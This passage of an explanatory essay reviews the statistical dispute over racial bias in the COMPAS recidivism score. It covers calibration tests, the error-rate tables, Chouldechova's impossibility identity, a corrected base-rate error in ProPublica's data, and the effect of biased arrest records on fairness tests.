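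For any arrest, the largest gap between white and Black defendants is among those with low scores. In the low-risk category, 408 of 1,407 white defendants (29 percent) and 473 of 1,346 Black defendants (35 percent) had a new arrest. The difference of 6 percentage points is about 3.5 times its standard error, with a p-value of about 0.0006, so it is significant even at the 0.001 threshold that Flores and colleagues had told ProPublica to use. The gaps in the medium category (53 and 56 percent) and the high category (73 and 75 percent) are smaller and could easily be due to chance.

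Part of the low-risk gap may reflect the width of the category, which covers scores from 1 to 4. If Black defendants in it had more 3s and 4s, they would have more new arrests even if each score corresponded to the same arrest rate regardless of race. The regressions avoid this problem by using the decile score, and they give weaker evidence of a difference. Adding race to the model for any arrest barely improves its fit (p about 0.19). An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.09 runs from 0.96 to 1.24, which is compatible with either no difference or a moderate one.

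The results for violent arrest support the article's claim less well. Flores and colleagues wrote that Black defendants had violent arrests "at a much higher rate" than white defendants in all three risk categories. The rates were 13 percent for Black defendants and 9 percent for white defendants at low risk, 27 and 22 percent at medium risk, and 47 and 38 percent at high risk. These differences are hard to reconcile with a score that translates into roughly the same likelihood regardless of race.

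Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp relied on the regression, in which they described race as insignificant once the score was included. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, improves from -1644.70 without race to -1642.12 with it. Doubling the improvement gives a test statistic of 5.16 and a p-value of about 0.02, so race is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.001. The article's regression tables do not define their asterisks. If an asterisk means significance at 0.001, the table is correct to show none beside the odds ratio of 1.24 for race. An approximate confidence interval for that odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.49.

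Other ways of running the test give different verdicts. Aguinis and colleagues describe a procedure that begins by adding race and the interaction together, and asks about intercepts and slopes separately only if that first step shows a difference. Here the first step gives 5.18 for two added terms and a p-value of about 0.075, so someone following the procedure strictly would stop and report no bias. In their later article, Aguinis and Culpepper recommend choosing between the models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises each extra term. By that measure the best model for violent arrest is the one with a racial difference in intercepts and none in slopes, while for any arrest the model without race wins very narrowly. (Their simulations used ordinary linear regression, so the advice carries over to these models only by analogy.)

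The evidence of an intercept difference for violence is therefore moderate, and noise in the scores could explain the difference. But a judge sees only the printed score, and the same score would correspond to arrest rates that differ between groups, whatever the cause.

In every one of these gaps, Black defendants had slightly more recorded new arrests than white defendants with the same score. Under the testing standard, a score biased against Black defendants would show the reverse. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger file. The arrest rates of the two races at a given score differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the rate was usually higher for Black defendants, but the difference was not significant. Flores and colleagues overstated how closely the two groups match, but the mismatch helps their case against ProPublica, because if COMPAS errs by this standard,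 it understates Black defendants' recorded rearrest.

### The error rates

After July, Flores and colleagues added two tables that address ProPublica's actual finding. The tables count false positives and false negatives at both cutoffs, as required by the group's objection to ProPublica's two categories.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| **Medium and high scores count as higher risk** | | |
| False positive rate | 22% | 42% |
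| False negative rate | 50% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 65% |
| **Only high scores count as higher risk** | | |
| False positive rate | 5% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 80% | 62% |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 75% |

At the lower cutoff, 641 of the 1,514 Black defendants with no new arrest had a higher-risk score, compared with 282 of 1,281 white defendants. The Black rate is 1.9 times the white rate, matching ProPublica's "almost twice". At the higher cutoff, the numbers fall to 211 and 61, and the ratio rises to 2.9. The gap shrinks from 20 to 9 percentage points because far fewer defendants of either race score 8 or above. The difference is statistically significant at the 0.001 level at both cutoffs.

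Flores and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's disparity but interpreted their tables differently. They pointed out that raising the cutoff lowers the false positive rates and raises the false negative rates in both groups. They called these changes "reversals" and concluded that the recommended practice gives "a somewhat different pattern of results". Later in the article, they wrote that the reanalysis calls into question the validity of ProPublica's conclusions.

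But raising the cutoff on any score will usually do this. If fewer people count as higher risk, fewer of those without a new arrest will be wrongly flagged, and more of those with a new arrest will be missed. Neither change has anything to do with race. To damage ProPublica's finding, a reversal would have to bring the white false positive rate up to or above the Black one, but the white rate is lower at both cutoffs. The passage that introduces the two tables does not compare the races.

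Flores and colleagues could have made a better argument from the last row of each half of the table. A higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest at least as often for Black defendants as for white ones, which is compatible with unequal false positive rates when the groups have different base rates. Their objection about average scores came close to this argument, but they never applied it to the error rates. They instead attributed those rates to a faulty method, even though their own version of the method gave the same result.

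### The limits that the authors state

Flores and colleagues listed several limits. They had excluded defendants who were neither Black nor white and had not run the survival models. The second omission is awkward because they had criticised a result from one of those models as "data torturing" without re-estimating it.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp used new arrests as their only outcome, which affects how to read the small gaps between Black and white defendants with the same score. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, Black defendants could have more new arrests at a given score without committing more offences. A score that understates their arrests might then still overstate their offending, and no test on these data can determine whether it does.

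They also said they did not know how far the findings would extend to other samples, jurisdictions or instruments. They acknowledged that colleagues had read and commented on the article but that it had not gone through blind review. Their July draft had described the research as "yet to be published in a peer reviewed journal", and they kept that statement in the version *Federal Probation* published.

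## October 2016 to 2026: the mathematics, the data checks and the reception

In October 2016, a month after the rejoinder, Chouldechova explained how both sides' numbers could be right. The revised version of that paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), separated properties that had been conflated in the dispute. Flores and colleagues had tested calibration, and Chouldechova credits them with verifying it. Northpointe had defended predictive parity, which means that the positive predictive value above a chosen cutoff is the same in each group. ProPublica had asked for equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

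### Chouldechova's identity

Four quantities are tied together in any group of defendants:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The formula follows from counting. Suppose that in both groups the predictive value is 0.60 and the false negative rate is 0.40, and take 1,000 white defendants with a base rate of 39 percent. Of the 390 with a new arrest, 234 had a higher-risk score. Those 234 are 60 percent of everyone with a higher-risk score, so another 156 people had a higher-risk score but no new arrest. The false positive rate is therefore 156 out of the 610 people with no new arrest, or about 26 percent.

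For 1,000 Black defendants with a base rate of 52 percent, the same steps give 520 people with a new arrest, 312 of them with a higher-risk score. They also give 208 false positives among the 480 people with no new arrest, or about 43 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on how Northpointe built its score, so a judge whose guesses had the same predictive value and false negative rate would produce the same gap.

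The score can have equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants and keep its predictive value at 0.60 only if the false negative rates differ. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to 26 percent in this example, the score would have to miss about 65 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 40 percent of the white ones.

Chouldechova found that COMPAS came close to predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and every higher one, and that its error rates differed by race across the whole range of cutoffs.

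Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem at about the same time that does not require a cutoff. They showed that a calibrated score can have equal averages across two groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who do not, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The conflict between the two definitions of fairness was the best available reply to ProPublica, and the literature on test bias had described it forty years earlier. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points to a 1976 paper in which Hunter and Schmidt wrote that the two definitions "almost invariably conflict".

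Flores and Lowenkamp made the base-rate argument only later. In 2016 they and Bechtel had written that forcing COMPAS into two categories "discredits" ProPublica's main finding. In 2018 they wrote, with Holsinger and other colleagues, that once a tool has predictive parity, different base rates will "necessarily" lead to different error rates. This second argument, under which the disparity is real and should be expected, is different from the first and much better.

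The identity shows that some of these quantities must differ between the groups, but it does not determine which of them ought to be equal, so it does not settle whether COMPAS is fair. Long notes that ProPublica's reporters took the mathematics to mean that a score like COMPAS is "simultaneously fair and unfair".

### Whether equal false positive rates matter

Long, a philosopher then at New York University, thinks this is a mistake and that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In one of his examples, a teacher grades two sections of a course. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher is fallible in the same way with both, and one in five of the Bs given in each section should have been an A. In the first section, that makes 2 wrong Bs among the 20 papers that deserved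 an A, or 10 percent. In the second, it makes 4 among 10, or 40 percent.

A student in the second section who was wrongly given a B can complain about the grade. Long argues that the student cannot also complain that the section was treated unfairly, because the teacher held both sections to the same standard and a B was equally likely to be wrong in either.

On this view, fairness requires an appropriate threshold for acting on a risk. If jailing someone who would not have been rearrested is twice as bad as releasing someone who would have been, a judge should detain only people whose chance of rearrest is above two in three. Calibration matters because without it, a judge who uses the same score cutoff for everyone applies different risk thresholds to different groups. If a score of 8 meant an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60 percent chance for Black defendants,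 a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would be wrong about 20 percent of the white detainees and 40 percent of the Black detainees.

With a calibrated score and unequal base rates, equal false positive rates would require a double standard. A judge would have to detain some white defendants and release Black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long accepts that this could be right if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, but that reason would apply even if the base rates were equal. He also considers a case where a high score brings a cash payment instead of jail. Equalizing false positive rates would then make it harder for Black defendants to get the money.

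None of this is a defence of COMPAS. A calibrated score can still be needlessly inaccurate, or feed a bad rule for detaining people.

Chouldechova argues that the error rates still matter because they can lead to disparate impact, a term from discrimination law for a policy that falls more heavily on one group without being meant to. If a rule gives everyone above the cutoff a longer penalty than everyone below it, then among people who have no new arrest, the average penalty is higher for Black people than for white people. The gap equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the rejoinder's rates of 42 and 22 percent, and 30 extra days in jail for a higher-risk score, it is about six days per person. Chouldechova limits the argument to uses in which a high score brings a penalty, which excludes the intended use of the federal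 probation system's own tool, directing help to high scorers.

Long and Chouldechova disagree less than it seems. Long asks whether a score holds defendants to different standards because of their race, and a calibrated score does not. Chouldechova asks who is harmed by a policy built on the score. A county could accept both answers, keep the score and decide not to use it to jail people. The rejoinder deals only with Long's question. The grading example differs from the real case in one respect, because one section's papers can be worse without anything unfair having happened, whereas past policing may be part of the reason the recorded base rates differ.

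### Too many recidivists in the shared data

Both sides accepted ProPublica's base rates, which were wrong. Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, found the mistake by plotting the dates when people in the file were scored. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica kept those people in the file only if they had a new arrest.

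This let in 998 people, every one of them with a new arrest. The file had 3,251 people with a new arrest within two years when it should have had 2,253, an excess of 44 percent. The overall base rate falls from 45 to 36 percent after the correction. By race, the changes are:

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
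| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| New arrests among low scorers | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. The false negative rates hardly change either, because the 998 extra people had about the same mix of scores as the others with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

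The error affects the rejoinder more, and Barenstein names the rejoinder among the works that missed it. Its base rates of 39 and 52 percent are too high, as are its arrest rates for each risk category, its positive predictive values and the predicted chances of arrest it charts for each decile score. Its negative predictive values, the shares of low scorers with no new arrest, are too low. The file for violent arrests has the same error. If the extra people in the rejoinder's sample resembled those in the larger file, a rough estimate of the arrest rate for its high-risk category would be near two-thirds, rather than the 75 percent it reports.

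Barenstein did not rerun the rejoinder's regressions, so it is unknown how much the correction would change the odds ratio for race. Among people with higher-risk scores, the corrected data widen the gap in predictive value between the races from about 4 points to about 6, enough to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The gap runs in the same direction as before, so the correction does not support the claim that COMPAS overstates Black defendants' risk of arrest.

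Researchers have continued to use the uncorrected file. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), a paper on classifiers that can leave cases undecided, applies ProPublica's screening and counts 2,809 recidivists among 6,172 people, which gives the inflated rate of 45.5 percent.

### Arrest as a record of offending

Even the corrected data record arrests rather than offences. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how the results of tests of COMPAS would change if police were less likely to arrest white people who reoffend. They call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists".

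Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all score 6, and 50 in each group are arrested again. The score is calibrated for arrest. If another 10 of the white defendants committed offences that the police never recorded, then 60 white and 50 Black defendants reoffended, and a score of 6 overstates the Black defendants' risk relative to the white defendants'. The calibration test would still give the same result, because the unrecorded offences are not in the data.

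Since nobody can count hidden recidivists, Fogliato and colleagues worked out how many it would take to change the verdict. They assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records captured all reoffending by Black defendants. The second assumption is unrealistic, but it means that their figures can stand for the *extra* hidden offending among white defendants. They then applied a logistic regression test of the kind the rejoinder used:

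- If 7 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, COMPAS would fail the test however those people were spread across the scores.
- At 4 percent, it would fail under some arrangements and pass under others.

Given the recorded white base rate of 39 percent, the 7 percent figure means that the share of reoffenders who escaped arrest was about 15 percentage points higher among white defendants than among Black defendants.

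They also ran a simpler test, which compares the arrest rates of the two races at each of the ten scores. It found no significant difference in the recorded data (p = 0.49). This supports the rejoinder on arrests of any kind, without the controls for age and gender that make the rejoinder's own regressions harder to interpret. But 20 hidden white recidivists would be enough to reverse the result if they all had a score of 8, where the recorded gap was already widest. An algorithm found this worst case. When the researchers kept the hidden cases from clustering at one score, it took 30 to reverse the result.

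The rejoinder's other test is also sensitive to undetected reoffending. If 5 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being detected, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76.

Fogliato and colleagues found that equal reoffending rates would not necessarily remove the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants. They supposed that 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended undetected, which raises the white rate to the Black one. Under most assumptions about which defendants these were, the disparities grew. This contradicts a popular reading of Chouldechova's identity, that the gap is a harmless by-product of different base rates and would vanish if the rates were equal.

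Their method doesn't estimate how much bias the arrest records contain. The limited evidence they cite suggests that unequal enforcement has little effect on arrests for violent crime but a large effect on drug arrests. Surveys find that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. If enforcement does differ in this way, arrest records are more reliable for violent crime, where the rejoinder's tables show a poorer match between the races. The match is closer for arrests of any kind, but these include the minor offences for which the records are least reliable.

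### How others have cited the rejoinder

The abstract of Flores and colleagues' article on the federal courts' website is fairly careful, saying that ProPublica "failed to show that the COMPAS itself is racially biased". Organisations with an interest went further. A summary from the Crime and Justice Institute, where Bechtel worked, says that the report "refutes" ProPublica's article, and omits the report's stated limits. The vendor, equivant, also uses "refutes". The word is too strong, because the report only found no evidence of bias in one county's arrest records.

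Alaska's criminal justice commission kept a copy of the July draft online, though this doesn't show that anyone there relied on it.

In a 2018 article, Holsinger and colleagues wrote that several rejoinders had criticized ProPublica for failing to understand "base rates, percentages, and statistical significance", and they listed Chouldechova (misspelled "Chouldelkova") beside Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. Chouldechova's paper does not quite fit that description. She traced the disparity to base rates, but she also treated ProPublica's error rates as sound, answered critics of the cutoff by showing that the imbalance persists at a higher one, and explained how unequal error rates can harm Black defendants.

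Long makes a different mistake by attributing to "COMPAS's makers" the statement that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". His footnote cites page 44 of the rejoinder, where the sentence appears with "likelihood" instead of "chance". Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp did not make COMPAS. The 2018 article, which Flores and Lowenkamp co-wrote, states that its authors had no ties to the product or the company. The misattribution presents a reanalysis by outside criminologists as a company's defence of its own product.

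Computer scientists and statisticians at first cited the rejoinder for its calibration result, as Chouldechova did in 2017 and Fogliato and colleagues did in 2020. Fogliato and colleagues still listed it as an unpublished manuscript. Examples from 2026 are less direct. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) credits the approximate calibration of COMPAS to Chouldechova, who had credited Flores and colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the dispute as one between ProPublica and Northpointe and concludes that "Both were right".

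Coston, a statistician at Berkeley, cites the rejoinder in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) as one of four works showing that recidivism models rely heavily on age and prior offences. The rejoinder is weak support for this claim because its regressions include age but not prior offences. Coston also tested whether the COMPAS decile score predicts a new arrest better than it predicts being under 25, or being Black. The test could not establish either, and Coston treats the result as inconclusive. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

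Legal scholarship can discuss the criticism of ProPublica without citing the rejoinder. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, published in the *Indiana Law Journal*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) set out the statistical objections to findings of bias in COMPAS. Their footnotes at that point cite Northpointe's report, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, and Skeem and Lowenkamp's study of the federal tool, but not Lowenkamp's work on COMPAS in the rejoinder. This is only one article and can't represent the whole field.

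Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also reach the opposite conclusion from Flores and colleagues. They compared Black defendants with others who had similar recorded characteristics and estimated that race raises the average Black defendant's risk score by 12 to 19 percent. They call this effect causal, which is correct only if the recorded characteristics cover every relevant difference between the groups. ProPublica's 2016 regression had the same problem. Their legal argument is stronger. Critics of fairness constraints say that the constraints make predictions less accurate and so reduce public safety, but those critics measure accuracy against arrests. If arrests are a biased record of offending, some of the lost accuracy may only have been accuracy at predicting whom the police would arrest.
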